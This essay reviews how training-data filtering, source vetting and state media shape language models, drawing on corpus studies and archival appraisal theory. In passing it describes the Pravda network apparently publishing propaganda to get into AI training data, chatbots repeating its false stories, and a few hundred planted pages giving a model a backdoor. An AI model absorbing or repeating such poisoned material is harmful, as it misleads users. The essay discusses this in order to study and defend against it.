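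Some developers remove whole subjects from their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes sorting Russian text into 200 topic clusters and dropping those with keywords about geopolitics, history, war and LGBT matters, which made up about 5% of the Russian documents. A filter like this can remove a soldier's diary or an essay by a gay Russian writer along with state propaganda about a war.

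### Languages and dialects that software misreads

Web pages usually go through a language detector before they reach a quality filter. For *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label web text in 109 languages and varieties, then tested eight detectors on it. They used the F1 score, which falls both when a detector misses text in a language and when it assigns other text to that language. The detectors' average scores ranged from 43.5 to 79.3 out of 100, even counting only the languages each one covers.

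For many small languages, developers have little besides religious text to train a language detector on. One widely used detector, GlotLID, tends to pick out religious pages when it sorts web text, so a corpus in a small language may contain too much scripture and too little conversation. The true error rates may be higher than these. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used existing detectors to find the pages, so they had little chance of including text that all the detectors miss. Some volunteers also had very few documents to label.

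Filtering rules designed for English can also wrongly remove text in other languages. Many developers remove pages on which too few lines end in punctuation. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) drops this rule for Arabic because people often omit final punctuation when writing informally online. *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual corpus, adapts its filtering thresholds to each language. It rejects settings under which a single filter would have removed more than 75% of the text in at least one language.

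A corpus made for a less common language can still leave out people who might expect to be included. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) covers Standard Somali but not Maay Maay, a related variety. Its text comes from web crawls, so its makers couldn't find out who wrote it. Only 0.45% of the text comes from Wikipedia, so a developer who trusted Wikipedia but not the rest of the web would have almost no Somali text.

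The *GPT-NL Public Corpus* describes a similar risk in Dutch, where a language filter might rate dialect as "less Dutch" and remove it. The team therefore used software to score a sample of each collection for five languages and 11 other measures, such as repeated lines. People read examples from each range of scores, especially those close to the cut-off. The team then set separate thresholds for each collection and filtered the whole of it.

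This method is practical and needs only a sample and some readers who know the language. The team doesn't report how much dialect the method saved. The choice of sources may also limit the benefit. Municipal council documents supply about 39% of the corpus's Dutch tokens, and they are unlikely to contain much dialect. The corpus doesn't include a well-known collection of spoken Dutch, which has about nine million words and a wide range of dialects, but whose licence restricts commercial use of much of it.

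### Does absence harm the people left out?

All these studies show that filters remove some people's writing more than others'. There is less evidence on whether a model then serves those people worse.

The closest experiment here is by Nait Saada and colleagues, who trained models with 350 million parameters on increasingly strict selections of web text. They divided one of their reference collections into ten parts by quality score and measured how well each model predicted each part. As the selection became stricter, the models got steadily better at predicting the highest-scoring part and much worse at the lowest-scoring one.

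Better text might in principle make up for this by teaching a model skills that carry over to messier writing. When Nait Saada and colleagues mixed clean documents with deliberately damaged ones, training on the cleaner text improved predictions even for the damaged text. They didn't find this effect for pages that a quality classifier had ranked. A model that sees fewer low-scoring pages therefore seems to lose some of its ability to predict similar text.

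The experiment measured how well models predict text, and its low-scoring documents weren't in any particular dialect. To show harm to a group of speakers, researchers could train two otherwise identical models, one with the group's writing and one without it, and ask both the same questions in the group's dialect. Gururangan, Lucy, Deas and their colleagues didn't train such pairs. Gururangan and colleagues cite evidence that conversational systems work worse for speakers of minority dialects and argue that this is to be expected when training data is selective. That is plausible, but the poor performance could also come from later training or from how developers test their models.

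Leaving out text most clearly weakens a model when it removes a whole language, since a model can hardly learn a language it has never seen. A dialect shares most of its words and grammar with the standard language, so a model may understand it fairly well from little text. The share of the corpus needed could be quite small, since 0.1% of ten trillion tokens is still ten billion.

Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that answered in mainstream English. These users may still need the chatbot to understand them when they write in their own dialect. A developer could therefore have good reason to include that dialect in the training data even if the model never writes in it.

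### When people are better off left out

Some people don't want their writing in a corpus. Ziems and colleagues point out that many people never agreed to have their text in web corpora and don't know it is there. Lucy and colleagues accept that removal isn't always bad, because some authors object to training on their work. Deas and colleagues warn that collecting more African American English without the speakers' consent could endanger their privacy.

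The GPT-NL team put such concerns ahead of coverage. They used only text whose owners had given permission, directly or through a licence. When they turned Wikidata entries into Dutch sentences, they left out personal data about anyone without a Wikipedia page. A model trained on those sentences learns less about ordinary people, most of whom would probably prefer that.

Researchers face the same conflict when they study who is missing. Gururangan and colleagues didn't ask the students for consent, and many of the writers were minors, so the team trained no models on the articles and didn't release them. A developer would need to know a great deal about the people in a corpus to know exactly which groups it lacked, and the team notes that tracking authors' backgrounds on a large scale would amount to invasive surveillance.

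A writer's objection to being included is a good reason to exclude a page, but quality filters don't take it into account. They can remove the site of a home inspector who would be glad to be included and keep the articles of a correspondent who objects. They also do little to protect privacy, since the filters that Lucy and colleagues tested were more likely to keep individuals' pages than organizations' pages.

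## Do official and established sources carry a slant of their own?

A developer who draws up a list of trusted sources will probably put government sites, national broadcasters and established newspapers near the top. Strangers can't easily publish there, and the text is clean and well documented. But many governments decide what newspapers and broadcasters publish, so even without an attacker, a model trained on these sources may learn what a government wants people to believe.

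The most detailed evidence comes from *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), in which Waight, Yang and colleagues report six studies, five on China and one on 37 other countries.

### State-written news in an open corpus

The team first needed a way to recognize text that the Chinese state had written or selected, so they used two collections. One holds 530,694 newspaper articles that the central government scripted and ordered papers to print. The other holds 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping, through approved content. The team calls both kinds of text "state-coordinated".

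They then searched CulturaX, an open corpus made from Common Crawl, for Chinese documents that shared many five-word sequences with either collection. About 3.1 million of 189 million documents (1.64%) matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, between 3% and 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at close to the overall rate.

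The matches outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to 1. This ratio slightly overstates the state's reach, because it compares copies found anywhere on the web with pages on a single site. When the team searched for text copied from Wikipedia in the same way, state-coordinated text still outnumbered it by 12 to 1.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a blocklist of official sites would miss the other 2.7 million or so. A list of approved sources would keep out most of those pages, but some scripted text could still get in, because commercial newspapers in China print the scripts too and news outlets abroad sometimes quote them.

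### How scripted news changes a model's answers

To measure the effect on a model, Waight and colleagues took Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters that had been trained on very little Chinese, and continued its training on Chinese documents. They trained one version on scripted articles, another on unscripted news on similar topics from state-controlled outlets, and a third on ordinary pages from CulturaX. They then taught all three to answer questions, using the same set of English examples.

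The team used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to compare each version's answers to 144 questions about China with the original model's answers. If the extra training made no difference, the new answer would be more favourable to the Chinese government about half the time. At the first check, after 6,400 scripted articles, the new answer was more favourable almost 80% of the time.

Some of this effect comes from training on Chinese text of any kind. In a summary of the work, Waight and colleagues report that scripted news had the strongest effect, followed by other state media and then general Chinese text. The team also asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy. After training on 64,000 documents, the version trained on scripted news answered that China is a democratic country, while the version trained on ordinary web pages still called it autocratic.

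The 6,400 articles aren't a threshold for commercial models. Llama 2's training data had almost no other Chinese text to outweigh them, and they came last, when training tends to have the strongest effect. The experiment shows that scripted news can shift a model's answers, and that it shifts them more than other news about the same subjects.

### Signs of the same slant in commercial models

Outsiders can't inspect the training data of commercial models, so the team tested whether the models had memorized state-coordinated text. They gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of such text. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. The models had therefore probably seen the material in training.

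The team also put the same political questions to models in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 without knowing which language each answer came from. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China, compared with 52.8% for other questions, which is no better than chance.

Larger models showed a wider gap. When another model judged the answers, the Chinese answer was more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. The pattern also held for real users' questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

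The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. The team asked about each country's leaders and institutions in English and in the national language. Where the press was less free, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the country than answers in English. Where the press was freest, the answers differed little, or those in the national language were slightly less favourable.

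This comparison is a correlation, and Waight and colleagues say that none of the six studies is decisive alone. People writing in Chinese might be warmer about China than people writing in English even if the state never intervened. Countries with little press freedom also differ from others in wealth and in how much text their languages have online. The best test would be to train a commercial model twice, with and without state media, but only the companies can do that. The team argues that state control explains all six results better than any rival explanation. That seems right for China, where they could trace the text and test its effect on a model. For the other 37 countries, the explanation is plausible but rests on this one correlation.

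The main tests used models from 2023 and 2024. Waight and colleagues repeated three of the studies, including the one on 37 countries, with newer models. They present the repeats on the project's website, and they report in *Nature*'s version of the paper that the results held.

Institutions can also influence models in useful ways. In a smaller case study of vaccination schedules from more than 59 countries, the team found signs that text from public health bodies shapes models' answers. A parent who asks when a child's next vaccination is due would want the official schedule. Both kinds of influence are strong when institutions produce a lot of text, word it consistently, and write in a language that few people outside the country use.

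### State media in web crawls since 2013

Waight and colleagues traced one government's text. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) counted state media worldwide. They searched FineWeb and its multilingual successor for pages from outlets listed in State Media Monitor, a database that rates how much governments control the media they own or fund. They found 118 million articles in 114 languages. They classified the outlets as controlled, such as the Russian channel RT, or independent, such as the BBC.

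In the English crawls, controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The share jumped in 2016, when pages from controlled outlets more than doubled while those from independent outlets held steady. It jumped again from 2024, when pages from independent outlets fell to a fraction of their earlier number while those from controlled outlets changed far less. Li, Haider and colleagues attribute the second jump to publishers blocking crawlers.

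State media as a whole makes up very little of the English web, and multiplying the two sets of shares gives a clearer picture of the change:

| Share of all English pages | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All state media | 0.36% | 0.19% |
| Controlled outlets | about 0.14% | about 0.18% |
| Independent outlets | about 0.22% | about 0.01% |

Controlled outlets' share of the crawl is only slightly larger than it was in 2013. The main change is that independent public broadcasters' share has fallen to about a twentieth of what it was. An English-language model can still learn from plenty of private journalism and other text, which the database doesn't cover.

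The figures also depend on which outlets count as controlled. In 2025, State Media Monitor moved the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America and Radio Free Europe, from independent to controlled. Li, Haider and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to every year, so about nine million American pages count as controlled, including those from before the change. With the 2022 labels, the controlled share still rises, but from 33% to 82%. A developer who had put Voice of America on a list of trusted sources in 2024 would have had to review it a year later and decide whether its older articles were still acceptable.

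In some smaller languages, state media supplies much more of the text:

| Language | State media as a share of pages | Controlled outlets as a share of state media |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian, Latin script | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Scottish Gaelic | 6.4% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |
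| Russian | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | 74.8% |

(The database has no rating for some outlets, so the rest of a language's state media isn't always independent.)

A high share isn't bad in itself. For Māori and Scottish Gaelic, public broadcasters provide edited text that a developer would have trouble finding elsewhere. The Uyghur figure doesn't show how much Uyghur text follows Beijing's line, because the controlled group includes Radio Free Asia, an American broadcaster, as well as Chinese outlets.

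The Chinese figure of 0.2% is about an eighth of the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found. The two teams used different corpora and definitions, but much of the gap probably arises because Li, Haider and colleagues counted pages by web address, while Waight and colleagues counted them by wording, which also picks up copies on other sites.

### The gap that departing publishers leave

Private news publishers are also leaving the crawls. Site owners can use a file called robots.txt to specify which pages crawlers may visit. Crawlers don't have to comply, but those run by the large AI companies generally do. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compares these files on 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades news outlets for accuracy and bias.

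Among sites with such a file, 60.0% of the reputable ones blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. On average, a reputable site's file named 15.5 AI crawlers, and a misinformation site's file named fewer than one. Archived copies show that the share of reputable sites blocking at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025, while the share of misinformation sites stayed below 10% throughout.

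The team's counts give a rough idea of how blocking could change a corpus. Their sample had 3,299 working reputable sites and 672 working misinformation sites, or about five to one. If a crawler were on every blocking site's list and obeyed them all, it could still visit 1,391 reputable sites and 627 misinformation sites, or about two to one. Few crawlers are on every list, so the real change is smaller. Between 40% and 50% of reputable sites block CCBot, the crawler that collects Common Crawl.

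State outlets have less reason to withdraw their articles from training data. Waight and colleagues point out that these outlets don't depend on readers' money the way independent newspapers do, and that many have no paywall. A government that wants people to read its version of events has a strong reason to keep it free.

Vetting therefore takes more than choosing good sources for a list. A developer may approve an independent newspaper whose publisher blocks crawlers or wants payment, while the state news agency on the same list is free and available in a dozen languages. A developer who approves both and takes what is available will end up with mostly state text. Paying for licences would help, but a small developer may not be able to afford them. Approving only independent outlets would not remove scripted text that those outlets have copied.

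### Putting rival governments' sources together

Official sources can slant the same event in opposite directions. Li, Haider and colleagues compared Russian and Ukrainian state media on Crimea, the peninsula that Russia seized in 2014. Russian outlets wrote that Crimea had "rejoined Russia", and Ukrainian outlets wrote that Russia had annexed it. Both versions have clear provenance, but training on both may not cancel out their slants.

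The two sides don't publish equal amounts, however. The sample of English articles from controlled outlets contained 215,984 from Russia and 4,066 from Ukraine, or 53 to 1. The team sorted the claims in these articles into 1,476 topics, and more than 1,100 of those topics contained only Russian claims. A developer who approved both countries' outlets and included all their articles would get an English corpus in which Ukraine's side barely appears.

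The team also tested models that looked up state media before answering, which differs from training on it but hints at how mixed sources behave. They asked four models, all now old, which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, in the languages of the countries involved. The answers varied more between languages when the models drew only on outlets from the country matching the question's language, and were more consistent when the models drew on outlets from all the claimants.

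Consistent answers weren't necessarily more accurate. The team measured accuracy as agreement with Wikipedia, which state media lowered in 8 of 16 set-ups and raised in only 2. The pooled outlets caused the largest drops. This measure can't show whether Wikipedia itself is right about a disputed border.

### One developer's answer to Russian propaganda

The Latvian company Tilde tried to remove state influence from the training data for its model, which has 30 billion parameters and covers 34 European languages. The developers dropped Russian documents about geopolitics, history, war and LGBT matters. *TildeOpen LLM* explains their reasons at length.

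Tilde's team first blocked websites, which it regarded as a legal duty. European Union law has banned the distribution of several Russian state outlets since March 2022, and national regulators such as Latvia's have added more. The blocked sites include the Pravda network, which a French government agency exposed in 2024. The network consists of more than 190 websites and published over 3.6 million articles that year, apparently more to get into AI training data than to reach human readers. In an audit that the team cites, ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false stories in about a third of their answers. Some of the chatbots may have found the stories by searching the web, which cleaning the training data would not prevent.

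After blocking sites, the team still found a good deal of anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text, as one would expect if state text spreads by copying. They therefore removed whole subjects from it.

The main argument for this is that Russian law restricts what people can publish online. Since March 2022, people in Russia who publicly oppose the war in Ukraine have risked up to 15 years in prison, and a law from December 2022 bars almost any public expression about LGBT people that departs from the state's position. Most Russian web text comes from inside Russia, so on these subjects it reflects what people may legally publish more than what they think, even if a developer collects all of it.

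That is a strong argument against treating the unfiltered text as neutral. But a filter that works by subject also excludes perspectives, because it removes whatever the war's critics managed to publish despite Russian laws that silence them, along with reporting by Russian journalists in exile. Tilde's team partly accepts this objection, acknowledging that strict filtering may lose social and cultural nuance, such as that found in forum discussions.

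The filter also applies to only one language. Tilde's team argues that people writing in the model's other languages can express a range of views. The law allows this in most of the countries concerned. But by Li, Haider and colleagues' count, state media supplies 3.1% of Hungarian pages and 3.4% of Turkish ones, compared with 1.0% of Russian pages, and controlled outlets produce more than 90% of the state media pages in both Hungarian and Turkish. Tilde trained its model on both languages without filtering by subject.

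Nobody knows whether the filter worked, because the team ran no tests for political bias. No suitable tests exist for most of the model's languages, and the team warns that the model may still repeat Russian propaganda. A narrower method would be to search for known state texts by their wording, as Waight and colleagues did, and remove only the copies. This would keep a critic's essay about the war, but it requires a collection of the state's texts and would miss reworded propaganda.

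### Political lean without a censor

Training data can lean politically even where the press is free. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the English training data of three open model families and had two language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Training data | Main contents | Left | Right | Left for each right |
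|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Named collections plus some web text | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| RefinedWeb | Filtered web text | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Dolma 3 | Mainly filtered web text | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Higher-quality text for late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| OLMo 3 fine-tuning data | Example conversations | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| OLMo 3 preference data | Pairs of better and worse answers | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

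Most documents have no political lean, but left-leaning ones outnumber right-leaning ones everywhere. The true imbalance may be larger, because the labelling missed more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in tests on news articles. The labels follow American party politics, so they fit other countries less well.

The Pile and RefinedWeb make a useful comparison, since the makers of one chose most of its collections by name and the makers of the other filtered a crawl. Ceron and colleagues scored each corpus on eight policy issues:

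stance = (documents in support − documents against) ÷ (documents in support + documents against)

The score runs from −1, if every document that takes a view opposes the policy, to 1, if every one supports it. The Pile scored 0.54 and RefinedWeb 0.59 on stronger environmental protection, and −0.47 and −0.49 on free markets and deregulation. Across all eight issues, the correlation between the two corpora's scores was 0.997, where 1 is the maximum. Choosing collections by name therefore seems to have made almost no difference to the political lean, though The Pile's own web text may account for some of the similarity.

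The lean also appears in a count by outlet, which doesn't rely on labelling each document in the corpus. Ceron and colleagues identified the political documents from 94 of the most visited American news sites. In the three corpora that record web addresses, left-leaning outlets supplied 80% to 86% of these documents. But 74 of the 94 outlets, or 79%, were left-leaning, which the team defined as having published more left-leaning than right-leaning articles. A curator who approved all 94 and took the same number of political articles from each would get nearly the same imbalance.

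### Does later training remove the lean?

After pretraining, developers teach a model how to answer questions. In OLMo 3, the one family with public data for every stage, this later training strengthened the lean instead of correcting it. The fine-tuning and preference data contained fewer political documents than the pretraining corpora, but those documents were more one-sided.

Ceron and colleagues tested whether the models' answers also had a political slant, using 239 policy statements from websites that help European voters choose a party. They gave the models each statement in 72 wordings, 30 times each, to separate consistent positions from effects of wording. OLMo 3's answers already leaned left on most issues after pretraining. Later training kept that lean and made the answers more consistent.

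The models' stances closely matched those of their training data, with an average correlation of 0.88. Each correlation rests on only eight issues. The one for Pythia, the model trained on The Pile, was not statistically significant, partly because Pythia gave so many unusable answers. Ceron and colleagues stress that a correlation doesn't prove that changing the data would change the model by the same amount. They cite a study by Xu and colleagues that found a similar match between models and training data on cases before the US Supreme Court.

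Training that targets a model's political lean can reduce it. Ceron and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers made models slightly less left-leaning, and one in which changing a model's lean in one language also changed it in others. Ordinary later training doesn't target this lean, so developers can't count on it to remove what a model has picked up from its sources.

Ceron and colleagues don't recommend equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning documents. They consider true neutrality impossible, since giving every opinion equal space would mean including defences of Nazism. Their measure also does not assess accuracy. A report that gives correct temperature records and calls for lower emissions would count as left-leaning, and a developer who removed it for balance would also remove the temperature records.

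## What have archivists learned about deciding what to keep?

Archivists faced a similar problem long before language models existed. They can't keep every record, and any rule they use to choose slants what remains. They call this choice appraisal, and they have argued for a century about who should make it and on what grounds.

### Jenkinson and the untouched file

In *A Manual of Archive Administration* (1922), Hilary Jenkinson of Britain's Public Record Office argued that archivists should not choose which records to keep, because choosing would spoil the records as evidence. He took this position even though the First World War had produced about as many records as the office already held.

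A clerk writes a letter to get something done, and the office files it in case someone needs it again. Jenkinson called such records impartial because they weren't made for future historians. Hohmann (2016), in *On Impartiality and Interrelatedness*, warns that the word is easy to misread. It doesn't mean that the records are true or their writers trustworthy. A minister's letter may be full of lies and still be good evidence of what the minister told people. Records are also easier to understand together, since an order makes more sense beside the complaint that prompted it. An archivist who keeps only the important-looking letters removes that context, and the collection starts to reflect the archivist's idea of history.

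Someone still had to reduce the volume of records, and Tschan (2002) explains in *A Comparison of Jenkinson and Schellenberg on Appraisal* that Jenkinson left this to the offices that created them. An office could destroy what it no longer needed, as long as it considered only its own business. Jenkinson's "Golden Rule" was that if an accident wiped out the whole staff, a newcomer should be able to carry on from the files. He didn't want historians to advise, because they would favour records that suited their own research.

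The obvious objection to Jenkinson's rule is that offices sometimes want to destroy evidence. *Lessons from Archives* (Jo and Gebru, 2020), a paper on data collection for machine learning, gives the example of Gestapo officers who burned their organization's records at the end of the Second World War to avoid prosecution. Those officers broke Jenkinson's rule by thinking of more than office business, but the rule gives an archivist no power to stop them.

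### Schellenberg and the later reader

Theodore Schellenberg, of the US National Archives, thought archivists had to choose which records to keep. Between 1930 and 1952, the US government created seven times as many records as in all its earlier history. No government could afford to keep them all, and scholars could not have found what they needed among them. In *The Appraisal of Modern Public Records* (1956), Schellenberg calls the careful destruction of some records "a service to scholarship". Jenkinson called Schellenberg's ideas on selection "dangerous".

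Schellenberg separated a record's value to the office that made it from its value to everyone else. The second kind, which decides whether an archive should keep the record, has two parts:

- Evidential value is what a record shows about the office itself, such as how it was organized and what it decided. Schellenberg wanted archives to keep a minimum of this even if nobody could foresee a use for it, so that governments could be held to account.
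- Informational value is what a record shows about people, places and events. Here the archivist looks only at the contents. "We are not concerned with the source of the records", Schellenberg wrote in another book.

The two tests roughly match source vetting and content filtering. Schellenberg used both, and a record could earn its place by passing either one.

Judging records by their contents took a lot of work. When the government's auditing office offered the National Archives 65,000 cubic feet of records from 1776 to 1900, the archives' specialists reviewed them and then called in outside experts on military history, the American West and public administration. These experts had to judge whole series of records, because nobody could read every page.

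Schellenberg didn't think archivists could reduce this judgement to exact standards, and he didn't want them all to judge alike. If archives disagree, one may preserve what another discards. Language model developers have less of this protection. Desai and colleagues observe that developers commonly copy and build on one another's methods, so a page that one developer's filter rejects may well fail the next developer's too.

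### Whose records did the archives hold?

Schellenberg's method depends on knowing what later readers will want, and in practice archivists relied on what historians wanted at the time. In 1970 the historian Howard Zinn told the Society of American Archivists that its members' collections favoured government, business and the military and left the poor in obscurity. In the published version, *Secrecy, Archives, and the Public Interest* (1977), Zinn proposed that archivists campaign to open all government documents to the public and that they build up "a whole new world of documentary material" about ordinary people's lives. The second proposal goes beyond giving access to records that archives already hold, because it requires archivists to find records or even create them.

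F. Gerald Ham, then the society's president, took up the charge in a 1974 address. In *The Archival Edge*, he reports that one Midwestern state's archival guides never mentioned brewing, although the state was famous for it, so a researcher a thousand years later might conclude that nobody in Milwaukee knew how to make beer. New York City's archivist had told a newspaper that, apart from the mayors' papers, the city tried to keep only what might help it in a lawsuit. Ham warned that an archivist who simply followed historians' interests would be "a weathervane moved by the changing winds of historiography".

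Part of the trouble was that archivists collected whatever was easiest to get, a complaint Ham cites from a colleague, Gould Colman. Family papers often arrived unasked, but the records of a protest group might disappear when the group broke up. Ham's archive in Wisconsin had contacted civil rights and anti-war groups while they were still active, and Ham thought most of those collections would not otherwise exist.

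This kind of effort changed what archives held. By Ham's figures, records of labour, protest and social welfare had grown from under 1% of reported acquisitions to nearly a quarter over the previous thirty years, while personal and family papers had fallen from 38% to 14%. Ham wanted archives to go further and divide the work, so that each covered a different part of society.

That requires a plan of what society looks like. Hans Booms, a German archivist, agreed with Jenkinson that nobody could predict future research. He wanted society itself to decide what mattered and first hoped to learn this from opinion polls, but the method proved unworkable. Committees of historians did no better, because their members rated the records they used themselves as the most important. Booms eventually proposed keeping the records of the most important institutions that society relies on to carry out its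 wishes.

Helen Samuels in the United States and Terry Cook in Canada developed similar methods. In Samuels's method, the archivist first studies what an institution does, which for a university might include teaching, research and student life. The archivist then identifies which of these activities produce no records and tries to fill the gaps. In Cook's version, called macro-appraisal, archivists rank a government's functions and offices before opening any files.

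Critics doubted that this solved the problem, because someone still has to decide which institutions matter. Tschan argues that these planners had mostly replaced "important to historians" with "important to society". Tschan also quotes the archival theorist Luciana Duranti, who objected that the method assumes "good provenance equals good content". A developer who approves a source because a respectable institution publishes it makes the same assumption.

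### Silences and the case for restraint

Collecting more widely can fill only some of the gaps. In *Silencing the Past* (1995), the anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot described four points at which silences enter history, and each has a counterpart in a language model.

1. The making of sources. Some people leave no written trace, and some never write online.
2. The making of archives. An archivist turns a collection away, or a crawler or filter misses a page.
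3. The making of narratives. A historian leaves a document out of the story, or a model gives an answer that ignores something in its training data.
4. The judgement of what matters. A society stops asking about an event, or no test of language models covers it.

Research on content filters deals mostly with the second point, and removing the filters would do nothing about the first.

Verne Harris, a South African archivist, called the archived records of apartheid "a sliver of a sliver of a sliver". Officials had destroyed many records, some on purpose and some by accident, and archivists then kept only part of the rest. If one event in ten leaves a record, one record in ten survives and an archivist keeps one in ten of those, the archive documents one event in a thousand. Even if archivists chose with perfect fairness, they could not recover what was lost in the first two steps.

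Harris thought such gaps were inevitable, but Cook came to believe that archivists could help correct injustice by working with the communities that earlier collections had neglected. Some archivists went further and called social justice a duty of the whole profession. Mark Greene, an American archivist, opposed this in *A Critique of Social Justice as an Archival Imperative* (2013). He accepted that an individual archivist or institution might choose the goal, but argued that imposing it on everyone would politicize and damage the profession.

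There are practical reasons to share this concern. People disagree about what justice requires, and an archive needs papers from all sides. A landlords' association might not give its files to an archive whose stated purpose was to help tenants. Without those files, historians would know less about how landlords treated tenants.

Jenkinson's restraint can also help people with little power. Someone the state imprisoned unlawfully needs the prison's own files, complete and in order, and a court will trust those files more if no archivist has picked them to support a cause. Tschan describes a revival of Jenkinson's ideas among archivists who care about accountability and individual rights.

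The critics are right that choosing what to keep always involves a judgement of value, and Jenkinson avoided that judgement only by passing it to someone else. Hohmann defends Jenkinson's account as incomplete rather than wrong, and sees its lasting value in the warning that every selection loses something. Archivists can still be neutral in a modest sense if they set out their criteria in advance, apply them to friends and opponents alike, and admit what those criteria leave out.

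### From archives to training data

Jo and Gebru brought these ideas to machine learning in 2020. They argued that researchers usually start from whatever text is easy to get. At least 21 papers at one language-technology conference in 2019 used Twitter, other social media or online news, judging by their titles alone. Archivists start from a mission statement, which defines what the archive exists to document, and only then look for material.

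They describe the steps the Hoover archives at Stanford follow to get from their mission to deciding whether to keep a single document. The right-hand column below shows how each step would apply to an imaginary corpus of spoken English.

| Step | What archivists do | For a corpus of spoken English |
|---|---|---|
| Mission statement | Say which subjects or groups the archive covers | "Everyday speech from every region and age group" |
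| Collection policy | Say what to collect, what to refuse and where to look | Seek oral histories and refuse film scripts |
| Appraisal | Judge whether a collection fits, is rare and is authentic | Check who recorded a set of interviews, and how |
| Processing | Go through folders or items and remove private or irrelevant ones | Remove an interview that names a patient |

Committees make the first two decisions, and professional curators make the rest. Archivists record their reasons at each stage. They also work under codes of ethics, and some can lose their professional membership for violating a code. Jo and Gebru recommend that developers hire full-time data curators on similar terms.

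Jo and Gebru tried the approach on WebText, the corpus that OpenAI built from links on Reddit. A 2013 survey had found that American Reddit users were more likely to be young, male and urban. Jo and Gebru wrote a mission statement that openly described WebText as a collection of Reddit links, and another for a companion corpus of American English from people who seldom write online. To build the companion corpus, they suggested recording oral histories, sending collection kits to rural areas and working with community archives, which groups run to document themselves.

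Such a corpus would include people whom web text misses, but it would also accept material from strangers. A local archivist who meets the contributors can notice something odd, whereas an open upload page would give an attacker an easy way to add malicious material. Jo and Gebru mention a related criticism that the quality of community archives falls as the number of contributors grows.

They also admit that curation takes time and money, that companies have commercial reasons to keep data private, and that careful selection gives the selectors more power. They answer that involving several layers of people spreads this power more widely than having one engineer compile a dataset alone.

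Desai and colleagues argued in 2024 that pretraining corpora already work as informal archives. The people who build them select cultural material, describe it and control access to it, which affects what others can learn. On this view, filtering with a quality classifier is a form of appraisal, although the classifier's makers may think of it as a technical tool.

Desai and colleagues also show how long a choice of training data can last. Academic researchers built BookCorpus, a collection of books, to train a model that compared sentences. Google then used it to train BERT, an influential early language model, and other developers followed. Critics later found problematic content and probable copyright violations in BookCorpus. The original researchers no longer distribute it, but copies still circulate. Desai and colleagues therefore want developers to document what text they used and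 why they included or rejected text.

Some archivists welcomed the interest but felt the lessons left out their profession's central principle, provenance. In machine learning, the word usually means a document's chain of custody or the owner of its copyright. Archivists mean the whole setting in which someone created and kept a record, and they keep each creator's papers separate. Tom Nesmith, a Canadian archivist, gives the example of a fur trader's 1802 journal, written on birchbark. The trader wrote the words, but the use of birchbark came from Indigenous communities, and the trader had married an Indigenous woman. A family later preserved the journal, and editors and translators published it. A form with one box for "author" would miss most of this, so archivists doubt that documentation standards will help much unless developers also pay people to investigate and interpret the sources.

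Others have asked what developers owe the people described in records. In *The perpetual twilight of records* (2024), Rolan and Lewis extend Jenkinson's "moral defence" of records, the duty to protect them as evidence, to cover the dignity of the people in them. They argue that no one should use people's data without first getting their free and informed consent for a specific purpose, and that people should be able to withdraw that consent later.

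Rolan and Lewis's laboratory, which Monash University runs with the Australian Federal Police, is testing this on a hard case. It wants to train software to detect images of child sexual abuse without using such images, because using them would ignore the victims' wishes. The team is building two separate datasets, one of ordinary pictures of children and one of consensual adult pornography, and a system that lets the people pictured change their minds about consent. Rolan and Lewis acknowledge that repeated requests for consent can be a burden.

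A web corpus of billions of pages could hardly work this way. Withdrawal also has a limited effect after training, because deleting a picture or page from a dataset doesn't delete what a model has learned from it. The developer would have to retrain the model without the item, or leave it out of the next model. Ongoing consent is more realistic for small collections of sensitive material, such as the oral histories that Jo and Gebru propose.

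### Where a corpus differs from an archive

An archive keeps a document whole, with the records it was filed with and a note of who made it. A historian who opens a file of wartime propaganda can see the ministry's name on each bulletin and read the bulletin as evidence of what the ministry wanted people to believe. A language model learns from the same bulletins by predicting their words. It may learn some connection between the claims and the ministry, but ordinary pretraining includes no instruction to treat the claims as evidence of propaganda rather than as facts about the war.

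One of the main archival arguments for keeping everything is weaker for training corpora. A false document does little harm in an archive and may be one of its most valuable records, but in a corpus it can affect a model's answers to people who have never heard of it. The difference is greater still when the documents come from an attacker, since a few hundred planted pages may give a model a backdoor, while a forged letter misleads the historians who read it.

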